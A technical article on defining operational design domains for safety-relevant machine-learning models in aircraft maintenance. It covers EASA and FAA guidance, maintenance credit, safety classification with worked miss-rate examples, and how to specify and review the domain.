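# Operational Design Domains for Safety-Relevant Machine Learning in Aircraft Maintenance

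## What an operational design domain is and why maintenance models need one

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions in which a machine-learning component should work, and in which its developers have shown that it does. For a model that predicts aircraft faults, those conditions include the aircraft types and part numbers, the routes and climates, and the sensors and the quality of their data. Engineers use the ODD to choose training data, plan tests and recognise when they should no longer trust the model's output. European aviation uses definitions from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Few authors have written specifically about ODDs for maintenance, so much of the practice comes from cars and airborne systems.

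### Who decides on maintenance and who does it

Airliner maintenance starts from the manufacturer's instructions for continuing airworthiness, which specify what to inspect, service or replace, and how often. For large aircraft, manufacturers, operators and authorities work out the first set of scheduled tasks together by considering how each system can fail, whether the crew would notice and what would follow. Some of the resulting limits are mandatory, and an operator may not extend them on its own authority. The operator uses these instructions, tasks and limits to build a maintenance programme for its fleet, which the aviation authority approves.

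In the European Union, the continuing airworthiness management organisation (CAMO) manages that programme. Many airlines act as their own CAMO. The CAMO plans the tasks, tracks the life limits of parts, monitors reliability figures and orders the work. A maintenance organisation then does the work, in the hangar or between flights, and a licensed certifying engineer must sign the release to service before the aircraft can fly. A model's output can inform the manufacturer's engineer who sets an interval, the CAMO planner who calls a part in early, or the technician who is looking for the cause of a fault.

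Scheduled tasks fall due after a number of flight hours, flight cycles (a take-off and a landing) or calendar days. For some parts, the maintenance programme sets a fixed limit at which mechanics replace the part whatever its condition. For others, an inspector checks the part at intervals, and it is replaced only if wear has passed a threshold. Inspection works when damage can be detected well before it becomes dangerous. If a crack needs 3,000 cycles to grow from detectable to critical, an inspection every 1,000 cycles gives about three chances to find it. In condition-based maintenance, sensors monitor the part during operation, and the task falls due when the data show a need. Unplanned work also arises from pilots' reports, fault messages and unexpected findings during inspections.

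### The models and the data they use

A fault-prediction model estimates whether or when a component will fail. Its output is often a probability,

P(T ≤ t + h | T > t, x),

where T is the moment of failure, t the present, h the horizon (the next 50 flights, say) and x the data up to now. The data are mostly pressures, temperatures, positions and vibration levels from flight, together with fault messages. To learn from them the model also needs outcomes. Those come from removal records and from workshop reports, which show whether the part was really faulty when it came off.

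A model of remaining useful life (RUL) estimates T − t itself, in flights, cycles or hours, from much the same histories. A single figure is of limited use to a planner choosing between a hangar slot this weekend and one next month, so a good RUL model also gives the spread around its estimate. Few histories run to failure, because airlines remove important parts before they fail.

Other models mark possible cracks, dents or corrosion in photographs or in the output of test equipment. EASA's guidance includes a use case on X-ray, ultrasonic and thermographic images. For these models, the equipment, lighting and surface preparation matter as much as the aircraft does.

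The last group advises on inspection intervals or troubleshooting. An interval model proposes when to inspect an aircraft based on how the operator has used it, as in EASA's use case on corrosion. A troubleshooting model ranks the probable causes of a fault using fault messages and the text of technical logs. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists support for visual inspection and troubleshooting among the agency's concrete aviation uses, and EASA (2026) names predictive maintenance among the applications already being explored.

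### The definitions

Issue 2 of the EASA Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, separates the conditions for a whole system from those for its learned part.

The operational domain (OD) applies to the whole system. EASA defines it as the operating conditions under which an AI-based system is "specifically designed to function as intended", in line with its concept of operations, which describes from the users' point of view who will work with the system and in what situations.

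The system contains a machine-learning constituent, which EASA calls the AI/ML constituent. It is a bounded collection of hardware or software items that together support one function. At least one item contains a trained model, and the others do the conventional processing before and after it. In a fault-prediction system, the constituent would include the code that cleans the sensor data, the model, and the threshold that turns a score into an alert, but not the screen where the planner sees the alert. The draft industry standard has nearly the same definition. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of it, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), adds that the constituent counts as a single entity for assurance purposes, so the cleaning code needs the same attention as the model.

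The ODD refines the OD for this constituent. EASA's definition includes the operating parameters, the range and distribution of each, and the dependencies between them. If the parameters have ranges R₁ to Rₙ (this notation is not EASA's), the ranges alone define a box, R₁ × … × Rₙ. Dependencies rule out some combinations in the box, leaving a smaller region D, and a distribution over D describes how often each remaining combination occurs.

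If the permitted ranges are 0 to 41,000 feet for altitude and −70 to +50 °C for outside air temperature, a reading of +40 °C at 39,000 feet satisfies both. No aircraft will ever encounter air that warm at that altitude, so a record containing this reading points to a broken sensor. The distribution of conditions within the ranges also matters, because an error rate measured on one airline's flights need not hold for another's. Both airlines may stay inside every range while one operates mainly short coastal flights and the other mainly long flights in dry conditions.

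Three more of EASA's terms describe data that do not fit:

- An outlier lies outside the range of at least one ODD parameter.
- A novelty lies inside the ODD as written, but would have fallen outside if its authors had included a parameter they left out. If a supplier changes the seal material in a pump and the ODD has no entry for modification status, data from the new pumps are novelties.
- Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution than the training set. Despite the similar letters this is a separate idea from the ODD, and an input can respect every stated limit and still be OOD.

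The term "operational design domain" came from road vehicles. EASA adapted its definition from SAE J3016, the standard on levels of driving automation. The restrictions it gives as examples (environment, geography and time of day) suit a car better than a pump with six years of wear.

The definition allows a maintenance team to add the parameters it needs, such as part number, age since overhaul or sensor software version. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), one of the first rigorous treatments for aviation, starts from the data a model can encounter, whereas road-vehicle practice starts from driving scenarios. Data is the more natural starting point for maintenance because a fault-prediction model's inputs are records.

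### Why the usual description of operating conditions falls short

The European certification specification for large aeroplanes already requires engineers to identify "the aeroplane operating and environmental conditions" when they assess a system. EASA found this practice too informal for AI-based systems, so it named and defined the OD. It also found that a system-level description lacks the detail developers need to select data and train a model, so it added a separate ODD.

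The deeper cause is how a learned model gets its behaviour. In conventional software, a person writes a requirement and then code that meets it. A reviewer can trace one to the other and work out from the code what will happen at an untested value. A learned model takes its function from examples, and a reviewer can learn very little from its numerical weights. The usual measures of testing do not make up for this. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every neuron in a network is active to some degree on every input, so a single test case can reach 100% structural coverage. Structural coverage is therefore almost useless as a measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested, although it is informative for conventional code.

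The remaining evidence comes mostly from data, and it supports the model only for data of the same kind. EASA defines generalisation as the ability to perform well on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set. Someone therefore has to state what that distribution was. The agency's definition of a complete data set also depends on the ODD, because the set must sufficiently cover it. EASA treats a correct and complete ODD as a prerequisite for adequate data quality, and it expects developers to use the same ODD later to monitor data in operation.

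A pump's specification gives the temperatures the pump can endure, not the temperatures at which a model has learned to recognise a failing pump. The model's training data came from particular aircraft in particular years, with one standard of sensor and one set of workshop habits. These conditions can change while the model stays the same, for example when the airline leases aircraft from another region, when it opens a route into a desert, or when the supplier modifies the part.

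The resulting error is also hard to notice. If a vision system loses track of the runway, the pilot can look out of the window. If a fault-prediction model gives "no fault expected" for an aircraft unlike any in its training data, the planner's screen looks the same as it does when the prediction is reliable, and the planner may not discover the mistake until the part fails. With a written domain, the CAMO can at least compare the new aircraft with it before relying on the prediction.

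How detailed an ODD must be is still a matter of judgement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out a process for deriving an ODD in line with EASA's guidance and applies it to an airborne collision avoidance system. The resulting ODD is more detailed than others written for the same use case. Different teams can evidently produce rather different ODDs for the same function, so a reviewer cannot assume that an ODD is good enough just because one exists.

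### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Europe has guidance, a proposal and a draft standard, but no aviation rule in force that requires an ODD for a maintenance model.

EASA published the guidance, Concept Paper Issue 2, on 6 March 2024. It covers models that stay frozen after approval, at two levels of AI. At Level 1, the system supports a person, who decides and acts. At Level 2, the system may select and carry out actions while a person oversees it. The paper applies to maintenance where a system helps schedule or perform certain safety-relevant tasks. EASA says that the paper is not definitive guidance and offers it as an aid to approval until rules exist. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the agency currently applies its objectives to individual projects through special conditions and certification review items. Both instruments are part of product certification, so they suit a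 model on board an aircraft better than one on an airline's server.

The rules themselves are to come from rulemaking task RMT.0742. Its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, use Issue 2 as their basis. They list the continuing airworthiness regulation, No 1321/2014, among the texts to amend, and CAMOs and maintenance organisations among those affected. This is the clearest sign so far that the requirements will apply to maintenance.

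EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and presents it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The specifications are general, and EASA has left adapting them to each field of aviation for later. A flight-school head of training cited in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists the operational domain among the proposal's main subjects. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them.

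A second proposal will incorporate the general framework into the regulations for individual domains. EASA planned it for 2026, according to the announcement in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, but had not yet published it in September. It will probably matter more to a CAMO than the first proposal.

On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The definitions above are from Issue 2, so anyone who drafts an ODD for approval should compare them with the wording of NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 3 before fixing terms in a contract or compliance document.

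A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, formed in 2019 and is still writing the industry standard, a single text with two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE's first ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the two organisations still aimed to publish in June 2026, but the standard is now late. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ED-324 as under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion document on use cases has a target date of June 2027.

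Publication of the standard will help maintenance only indirectly. The first issue covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples and are used in airborne systems or air traffic management. It also excludes the two most demanding assurance levels for airborne systems, A and B. A CAMO that follows the standard for a fault-prediction model on the ground will be applying it outside its scope.

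The United States Federal Aviation Administration has taken a different approach, working from individual applications and leaving broader standards for later. Even so, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins Aerospace included an ODD in the white paper it submitted when seeking approval for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes.

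## Deciding whether the model is safety-relevant

A fault-prediction model affects an aircraft through the maintenance that people do or omit because of its output. Whoever specifies the ODD therefore has to trace each output to a maintenance decision, and that decision to its possible effect in flight. The more serious the effect, the stricter the ODD must be. Loose limits may be enough when the worst result is a wasted hour in the hangar, but if a gearbox could seize over the sea, the team needs evidence for every range it specifies and a safe rule for anything outside those ranges.

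### Tracing an output to the aircraft

The trace starts with a list of everything a planner or technician can receive from the model, including no alert. For each entry, the team records who acts on it, which task changes, what else would catch an error, and what happens to the aircraft if the error isn't caught. Engineers already grade the effects of aircraft system failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and catastrophic usually means losing the aircraft and many lives.

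Under EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024), which covers vibration monitoring on large rotorcraft, an applicant who wants to rely on the monitoring identifies each type of damage and grades how severe the resulting failure would be if the damage went undetected. The severity depends on the part, so a simple model for a critical bearing starts with a higher grade than a sophisticated one for a cabin fan.

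The most obvious error is a missed fault, and how much it matters depends on which inspections remain in the maintenance programme. If mechanics still inspect the part as often as they did before the airline bought the model, a miss leaves the aircraft about as safe as it was then, but if they have stopped, the part can run to failure.

A false alarm can affect safety as well as cost, because mechanics have to open up the aircraft to investigate it. Aerossurance's *Helicopter HUMS Maintenance Credit* describes invasive inspection and disassembly as carrying an inherent risk of maintenance error. Suppose a fleet makes 200,000 flights a year and the model raises a false alarm on one flight in 1,000. Mechanics then open 200 healthy assemblies a year, and each time they may leave out a seal or a locking pin.

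Wrong deferrals are possible because airlines may fly with certain equipment inoperative for a limited time, under conditions in a minimum equipment list (MEL). A technician might use health data for a check the MEL requires, or dismiss a fault message because the model detects no fault. Either way, the aircraft can leave with a defect that nobody has examined. The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (AC 43-218, 2022) gives the use of health data in an MEL procedure as an example of an airworthiness determination.

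An unjustified interval extension can stay hidden the longest. *Route to Condition Based Maintenance in the Commercial Aviation Industry* (Daverschot, van Doeselaar and colleagues) explains that aircraft of the same configuration currently get identical maintenance, with enough margin to cover differences in how airlines fly them. The Airbus team wants to use recorded flight data to tailor structural inspections to each aircraft. If the usage model underestimates fatigue, every aircraft the airline applies it to loses some of that margin, and there may be no sign of trouble until the next inspection, years later.

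### EASA's scope and its AI levels

EASA's Concept Paper applies to maintenance systems that support the scheduling or performance of two groups of tasks. The first group detects or prevents unsafe conditions in time:

- Airworthiness limitation inspections are mandatory inspections in the manufacturer's instructions.
- Certification maintenance requirements are periodic checks, mostly for hidden failures, on which the aircraft's safety assessment relies.
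- Safety-category tasks are scheduled tasks that the original maintenance analysis selected because the failure would affect safety.

The second group consists of critical maintenance tasks, which could create an unsafe condition if done badly. A model whose false alarms lead mechanics to work on the flight controls unnecessarily may therefore be in scope, even if it never misses a fault. Scheduling is also in scope, even when the planning tool runs on an office computer with no connection to the aircraft.

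The AI level answers a separate question, namely how much the system decides:

| Level | What the system does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information, including by prediction | Full |
| 1B | Supports the choice between courses of action | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions automatically under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Takes some decisions and actions itself under supervision | Partial |
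| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as safeguard | Limited, upon an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

A model that shows a failure probability would normally be Level 1A. If it recommends replacing the part now, inspecting it or waiting, it is Level 1B. Software that moved the inspection date by itself would probably reach Level 2. The applicant classifies the system by its full capability and, if in doubt, assumes the higher level. A newer list of levels, in a paper EASA presented to the Asia-Pacific directors general of civil aviation in September 2026, also has a Level 0 for automated information handling with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions. A fault prediction that a planner acts on cannot be Level 0.

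These levels do not measure how much harm a system could cause. A Level 1A prediction could be the only reason an airline leaves a cracked fitting uninspected, while a Level 2 system might only order replacement cabin lamps. EASA adjusts its objectives for both criticality and AI level, so a team needs to determine both.

The level also affects how well a system fits the existing maintenance rules. EASA reads the continuing airworthiness regulation as assuming that a person signs off each task and a person releases the aircraft. It expects Level 1 systems to need no change to these rules. Safety-related uses would still need assurance, because EASA intends to apply its general AI framework to them under the current rules. At Level 2, a person would still have to sign for work the system had done, which may limit what the system can do. Level 3 would require major changes, because systems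 would withdraw unfit aircraft from service instead of people declaring aircraft fit.

Applicants for airborne systems can adapt established safety-assessment standards, but EASA had no equivalent for maintenance when it published the Concept Paper. It planned to develop an AI-specific risk assessment through its rulemaking task. For now, a CAMO has to borrow a method, and the helicopter guidance is probably the closest fit. The CAMO should also expect EASA to resist learned components in the most safety-critical uses. In fields that use assurance levels, EASA will initially refuse them at the most demanding levels, and it limits models trained without labelled examples to the lowest level.

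### What independent verification would require

In its September 2026 paper, EASA says that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is fit for its use, if people fully and independently verify its output. If the organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA offers the paper as a contribution to international discussion, so this position indicates a direction and is not yet a rule.

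The word "fully" is difficult to apply in maintenance. When a model raises an alert, a mechanic usually verifies it by inspecting the part before replacing it, but when the model raises no alert, nobody inspects the part. An airline could therefore truthfully report that its mechanics check every alert, even though nobody checks the more dangerous output, the absence of an alert. Similarly, an inspector who opens only the photographs the model has marked will miss a crack in an unmarked one, so full verification requires examining every photograph.

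A check on the model can also be less independent than it appears. A planner who reviews the sensor trend behind a prediction is using the model's own input, so a faulty sensor will distort both the prediction and the review. EASA's helicopter guidance allows less demanding safety objectives for a vibration monitoring system if other tasks or means of monitoring, fully independent of that system, could also find the damage. The applicant has to show that these can detect the damage, and that at least one opportunity to do so falls between the point where the damage becomes clearly detectable and the failure. Two or more opportunities can justify a larger reduction in the safety objectives.

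An existing scheduled inspection can provide independent verification, because it takes place whether or not the model has raised an alert. The maintenance programme is therefore the first place to look for it.

### Advisory use and maintenance credit

Helicopter engineers faced this problem long before machine learning became common. HUMS entered service as an additional safety measure for offshore flights, and operators soon hoped to use its data to replace some physical inspections. Approval to do so is called maintenance credit.

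The FAA's early guidance was a section of its circular on large helicopters, AC 29-2C, called Miscellaneous Guidance 15 or MG 15. Lougee (2002), in *HUMS*, identifies its key elements, beginning with an end-to-end assessment of criticality that includes the ground computer as well as the sensor. The applicant validates the credit, including the monitoring technique, the algorithm and the criteria for rejecting a part, and defines how maintenance staff respond to the data. Other mitigating actions can lower the criticality. HeliHub (2010) reported that no application for maintenance credit had yet succeeded.

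EASA no longer recognises MG 15 for certifying vibration monitoring systems, so a European applicant should start from the 2024 text, which distinguishes three purposes for monitoring. The first is to provide supplementary information on a "no hazard/no credit" basis, which leaves all existing protection in place. The second is to meet an operating rule that requires monitoring, for example offshore. The third is credit, where airworthiness relies on the monitoring, including when it complements or replaces an essential maintenance task.

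For supplementary systems, the documents must state that the installation brings no safety benefit, and they must not let it replace any task on which airworthiness depends. One commenter told EASA that denying any safety benefit "promotes a falsity", since extra data can prompt maintenance before a dangerous failure. That seems right about what happens in service, but the wording makes more sense as a limit on what anyone may claim. The operator can still benefit from the system but cannot use that benefit to justify doing less maintenance.

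The FAA's AC 43-218 extends the idea to operators of other aircraft, including airlines. The FAA uses the term "maintenance credit" where health data are the sole source of information for judging airworthiness and for adjusting the interval or scope of maintenance. A mechanic who reads tyre pressures from the monitoring system instead of using a gauge is relying on the data in this way. Such uses need FAA authorisation, unlike tasks that an operator sets itself and that have no influence on airworthiness. If the monitoring fulfils an airworthiness limitation, a certification maintenance requirement or an airworthiness directive, the failure it covers counts as "Critical" by default. The FAA also does not allow health monitoring to replace a required inspection item, which is work that a second, authorised person must inspect.

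MSG-3 is the joint analysis that produces a large aircraft's first scheduled tasks. Once the analysts have chosen a conventional task, they consider whether health monitoring could replace all or part of it. The safety category is assigned to the failure, so adding a sensor doesn't lower it. The analysis results in an approved maintenance review board report, and the FAA circular refers to reports that recognise such alternatives. Operators can use the monitoring data to lengthen or shorten the interval of a scheduled task. An issue paper from EASA (2023) similarly adds HUMS measurements, such as power usage in the drive train, to flight hours and cycles as units for helicopter intervals, but only where the HUMS is certified for credit.

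Credit remains uncommon. *Regulatory Aspects for Health Management in Aviation* cites a 2023 white paper by the airline association IATA, which said that regulators, operators and manufacturers still did not recognise certified credit for health management. That is probably too sweeping, since SAE International's *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* includes examples of successful applications and mentions a precedent for using ground-based monitoring to meet the rules for twin-engine flights far from a diversion airport. Rajamani, in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, attributes part of the difficulty to scarce guidance for functions spread across several aircraft systems and the ground. A newer standard, SAE International's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management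 Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025), offers a general process and checklist for the whole chain, with integrity requirements that match the possible effect on the aircraft.

### One model, three uses

El Mir, King and colleagues (2023) note in *Machine Learning Requirements for the Airworthiness of Structural Health Monitoring Systems* that the output of structural monitoring can be equivalent to an inspection report, give an advisory indication or lead to different inspection intervals. The same model can serve all three purposes.

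A model estimates from vibration data whether a bearing in a helicopter's tail-rotor drive is deteriorating. If the bearing seizes, the pilot loses the tail rotor, which the team grades as catastrophic. Mechanics check the bearing by hand every 50 flight hours. The bearing seizes 160 hours after it becomes rough enough for a mechanic to feel, and each check finds the roughness nine times in ten. The model misses one deteriorating bearing in 20.

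If the model is used only as extra advice, the maintenance programme does not change. At least three checks still fall within the 160 hours, and the chance that all of them miss is at most 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The model is supplementary because the helicopter keeps that protection even if the model never works, and the model adds to it when it does.

Now the operator proposes to lengthen the interval to 100 hours. Only one check is certain to fall within the window, so the chance that both the mechanic and the model miss is 0.1 × 0.05, or one in 200. That is five times worse than before, with a model that finds 95% of bad bearings. In general, if each check misses with probability q, and the number of checks falls from n to k, the model's own miss rate m must satisfy

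m ≤ qⁿ⁻ᵏ

to preserve the earlier protection. Here that gives 0.1², or one miss in 100.

If the model replaces the check, k is zero and the limit is one in 1,000. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3,000 deteriorating bearings without a miss, or about 300 for the 100-hour interval. Hardly any operator has even 300 deteriorating bearings to test on, which helps to explain why credit is rare.

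| Use | Checks certain to fall in the 160 hours | Highest acceptable miss rate | What the ODD must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra advice | 3 | No limit for missed faults | Describe where alerts are useful |
| Interval of 100 hours | 1 | 1 in 100 | Support the miss rate throughout the domain and restore the 50-hour check outside it |
| Check replaced | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | Support the stricter rate throughout the domain and require a manual check outside it |

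The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but they may not be, because some defects are hard for everyone to feel and a mechanic who has seen a healthy score may check less carefully. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which could make even the advisory use safety-relevant if each one led to disassembly of the tail-rotor drive.

An applicant can also argue for lower safety objectives, which EASA may accept if the damage that precedes a catastrophic failure occurs no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. The evidence has to hold for the life of the part. According to the guidance, older service data may be misleading if the operator now intends to leave the part on for longer, as is often the case with an interval extension.

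The supplier cannot classify the model permanently, because the classification depends on how the operator uses the output, and that use can change gradually. For example, the model might run for two years as extra advice without anyone finding a missed fault, and someone might then suggest dropping the manual check. That suggestion is a request for credit, and the ODD written for the advisory use will probably be too loose to support it.

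### Does a human in the loop make the model advisory?

A planner or engineer makes the final decision in every Level 1 system, so a developer might argue, with some justification, that all such models are merely advisory. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude adviser received level D, a low assurance level, because it only makes recommendations and the pilot is always in the loop. Collins still had to provide the ODD, a description of the training data, and test results.

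That pilot also has other information about the flight, whereas a maintenance planner has no other information about the bearing unless somebody inspects it. In its September paper, EASA makes the general point that simply placing a human in the loop "is not enough", and asks that the person have a workable role, with training, alerts and the means to override the system.

AC 43-218 best shows that having a qualified person in the loop does not remove the need for authorisation. The FAA requires whoever determines airworthiness from health data to hold an appropriate mechanic's or repairman's certificate, but it still requires authorisation for this use because the data are that person's only source of information.

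A better test is whether the same person would still discover the fault in time without the model's output. The mechanic very likely would if the 50-hour check is in place. If that check is removed, the engineer's signature adds accountability but no new information about the bearing, so the model is doing a safety task. The team should record which inspection supplies the independent evidence, so that anyone who later proposes removing it knows that the classification and the ODD must be reassessed.

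## Writing the domain specification

Once the team knows which maintenance decision the model affects, it can write down the conditions in which people may rely on the output. It starts with the intended use and conditions for the whole system, and from these works out what the machine-learning constituent must handle and what part of that reaches the model. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) outlines the same order for the draft industry standard, with developers using the subsystem's requirements to define the ODD and the data sets. Teams that already have a large archive of flight data are often tempted to start from the data instead.

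### Intended use and operational domain

A statement of intended use should name the person who reads the output, the task that changes because of it, the faults the model should find and how far in advance. "Predicts valve failures" specifies almost none of this. The statement also helps the team judge whether approval is realistic. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes maintenance credit under the MSG-3 analysis as limited to non-safety tasks. A team that wants credit for a safety task should talk to the authority before spending a year preparing data.

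The applicant next defines the OD under EASA's objective CO-04. The definition is part of the concept of operations, which also covers the users, their tasks and a set of operational scenarios. These scenarios must include degraded modes, which in maintenance can be as ordinary as a mechanic entering the wrong serial number after swapping a sensor, or a workshop taking four months to report what was wrong with a valve.

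The route network, the fleet list and the maintenance programme supply most of the OD. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues) includes all foreseeable operating conditions in the OD. A desert route that opens next summer therefore belongs in it, even though the airline has no recorded flights on that route.

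In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues adapt a table from ISO 34503, a road-vehicle standard, for writing the domain specification. Each row gives one attribute with its place in a hierarchy, its value and its unit, and a qualifier marks the condition as included or excluded. Anything the table leaves out is assumed to have no effect on the system, and the team has to check that assumption. For a valve model, the assumption holds for the cabin layout but may fail for the workshop that overhauled the valve.

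The table's main headings are scenery, environment and dynamic elements, which suit an aircraft avoiding other traffic better than a valve. Kaakai and colleagues use three groups that fit maintenance more easily:

- Environmental parameters lie outside the product, such as air temperature, humidity and dust.
- Operational parameters lie within it, such as altitude, speed and their limits.
- System health parameters state whether the system must cope with deterioration, failed sensors or other failed components.

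The last group, health parameters, needs care in maintenance because the model has to estimate the part's health. An ODD that admitted only valves in good condition would exclude every case the model is meant to find. The health parameters should instead describe everything around the fault, including the sensors, the neighbouring components and the part's age. Werner's columns combined with Kaakai's groups make a reasonable template.

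### Allocating the domain to the constituent and the model

The developer now breaks the system into functions and marks those that depend on a trained model. To meet EASA's objective DA-02, the developer writes requirements for the constituent that contains the model. These cover safety, information security, function, operation, interfaces and other areas such as scalability. The operational requirements include monitoring the ODD, detecting out-of-distribution inputs and recording data. The developer should write these now, because the software can't check a limit if it never receives the relevant value.

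Under Objective DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the ODD and traces each one to the corresponding OD parameter, if there is one. Some ODD parameters will have no counterpart because they matter only to the model. EASA's examples are camera contrast and blur caused by vibration. A maintenance team might add the sampling rate of a pressure signal.

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the allocation with an aircraft's flight envelope, the permitted combinations of speed and altitude. In their example, a machine-learning constituent covers the take-off part of the envelope, from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The developers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to 0 feet and above. The constituent must still handle a take-off at −500 feet, but its other software must keep that input from reaching the model and may use an alternative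 function instead. One constituent can contain several models, each with its own domain.

A lower-level domain is usually smaller than the one above it, or the same size. EASA allows a developer to narrow a range to the part where the model meets its requirements. In exceptional cases, a range can be wider than in the operational domain (OD), because training on a broader range may improve the model. For example, a developer might train a valve model on another airline's colder flights without intending to use it in those conditions.

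Werner and colleagues divide the detailed work into initialisation, refinement, and verification and validation. To initialise the ODD, the developer selects whatever in the OD is relevant to the constituent's function. The developer classifies each attribute as either a physical range or something that shapes the distribution of the data, though Werner and colleagues admit that this choice is sometimes subjective. For a bleed valve, air temperature is a range, while an airline's practice of taking off at reduced thrust affects the distribution because it changes how often each pressure occurs.

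Refinement begins by translating the attributes into quantities the constituent can perceive. In Werner's collision-avoidance example, the OD gives altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but the network that advises pilots to climb or descend needs only the height difference between two aircraft. Each can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network looks 60 seconds ahead, so the largest difference that matters is

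2 × 5,000 ft/min × 1 min = 10,000 ft.

The ODD therefore contains a relative altitude of −10,000 to +10,000 feet. A reviewer can recalculate that limit without seeing any training data.

The developer then adds the characteristics of the sensors and looks for other conditions that could affect learning. Existing data sets can help reveal missing attributes, but Werner and colleagues warn against generating the ODD from them because the data may not represent the real operating environment. They also found EASA's guidance unclear on whether a developer may specify an ODD from collected data. They worked down from the requirements instead.

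In maintenance, a mixed approach seems unavoidable because the airline's needs depend on its operation, while the available faults limit how many of those needs the model can support. Writing the OD first still helps, because the team can then see what it is giving up when it narrows a range.

### Ranges, dependencies and sources

Every row needs a range or list of permitted values, an expected distribution and a source, which is the sensor or component that produces the data. Werner and colleagues add the distribution and source columns when they move from the OD to the ODD. They left most distributions blank, except for constants, because they could fill them in only after collecting the data. A maintenance team can usually fill in more of them from the start because its airline already knows how often it flies each route.

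The format cannot express ranges that depend on another parameter, or conditions that develop over time, so it can describe only the union of all the ranges. This limitation affects maintenance more than most uses. EASA expects dependencies in both the OD and the ODD. Until someone extends the format, the simplest remedy is to number the rows and write the dependencies underneath as inequalities. A condition that develops over time can often become a single count, such as the number of dusty departures in a valve's last 500 flights.

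Numerical limits also permit mathematical proof. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life (RUL) of bearings for maintenance on the ground. These methods can prove that an output behaves as required for every input in a region, but someone must define the region first. EASA and Collins concluded that the tools need further development before they suit larger models. Collins also supplied three RUL networks of different sizes, with three properties to prove, for *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

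The choice of inputs affects how easy the ODD is to write. Cofer calls an ODD "simple" if it has a small number of well-defined scalar sensor inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum. A model that receives six summary figures per flight can meet that description. A model that receives three signals for 450 seconds has 1,350 inputs, and checking each value against its limits does little to show whether the curves look like those of a real flight.

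Narrowing a range in the ODD creates work for the system and safety assessments. If the airline operates at −28 °C but the developer stops the ODD at −20 °C, that limit is a derived requirement, because it comes from the learning process and not from a higher-level requirement. Under EASA's objectives DA-08 and DA-09, the applicant passes derived requirements to those assessments and determines their effect. Someone must then decide what protects the aircraft between −28 °C and −20 °C.

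EASA suggests that the team could stop refining the ODD when the model meets certain performance requirements. This is sensible as long as the team does not use the test data to refine the ODD. A team that keeps removing the conditions in which its model failed the test will eventually reach its target by fitting the ODD to the test data.

### Reviewing the specification

Objective DA-07 requires the applicant to validate the requirements, including the ODD. EASA anticipates a review by experts in integrating the affected system and in developing the constituent. The experts check that the parameters, ranges and interdependencies are correct and complete, and that the domain agrees with the constituent's functional requirements.

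Writing the domain specification for a maintenance model should involve at least a system engineer, a CAMO planner, an engineer from the workshop that strips the removed parts, and a data specialist. The workshop engineer is easy to forget, but may be the only one who knows that two suppliers' seals wear differently, or that "no fault found" sometimes means the test bench was out of service. The data specialist knows, for example, that a recorder update changed the sampling rate.

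A good way to run the review is to ask the experts whether the draft ODD includes each of the last 20 or 30 removals. If they disagree about a case, the wording is probably too vague. If they all agree that the model should not have judged a valve that the draft includes, a parameter is missing. Werner and colleagues similarly recommend using additional data sets and the relevant standards alongside expert judgement.

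Expert review is a fairly weak safeguard because experts share habits and can overlook the same thing. In 2023, Kaakai and colleagues wrote that aviation standards had no rigorous process for developing and validating an operational design domain, and they left that process to future work.

### What a maintenance domain has to add

Unlike an airborne system's ODD, which mostly describes a situation, a maintenance ODD also has to describe a history. None of the sources above lists parameters for it, so the following is based on how maintenance works, not on a published standard.

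The specification should first define the configuration by naming the aircraft type and engine standard, and then the part number and modification status of the monitored component. Parts move between aircraft, so the CAMO needs to track the valve's serial number as well as the aircraft's registration. A part number alone may not be specific enough if the supplier can change a material without changing the number.

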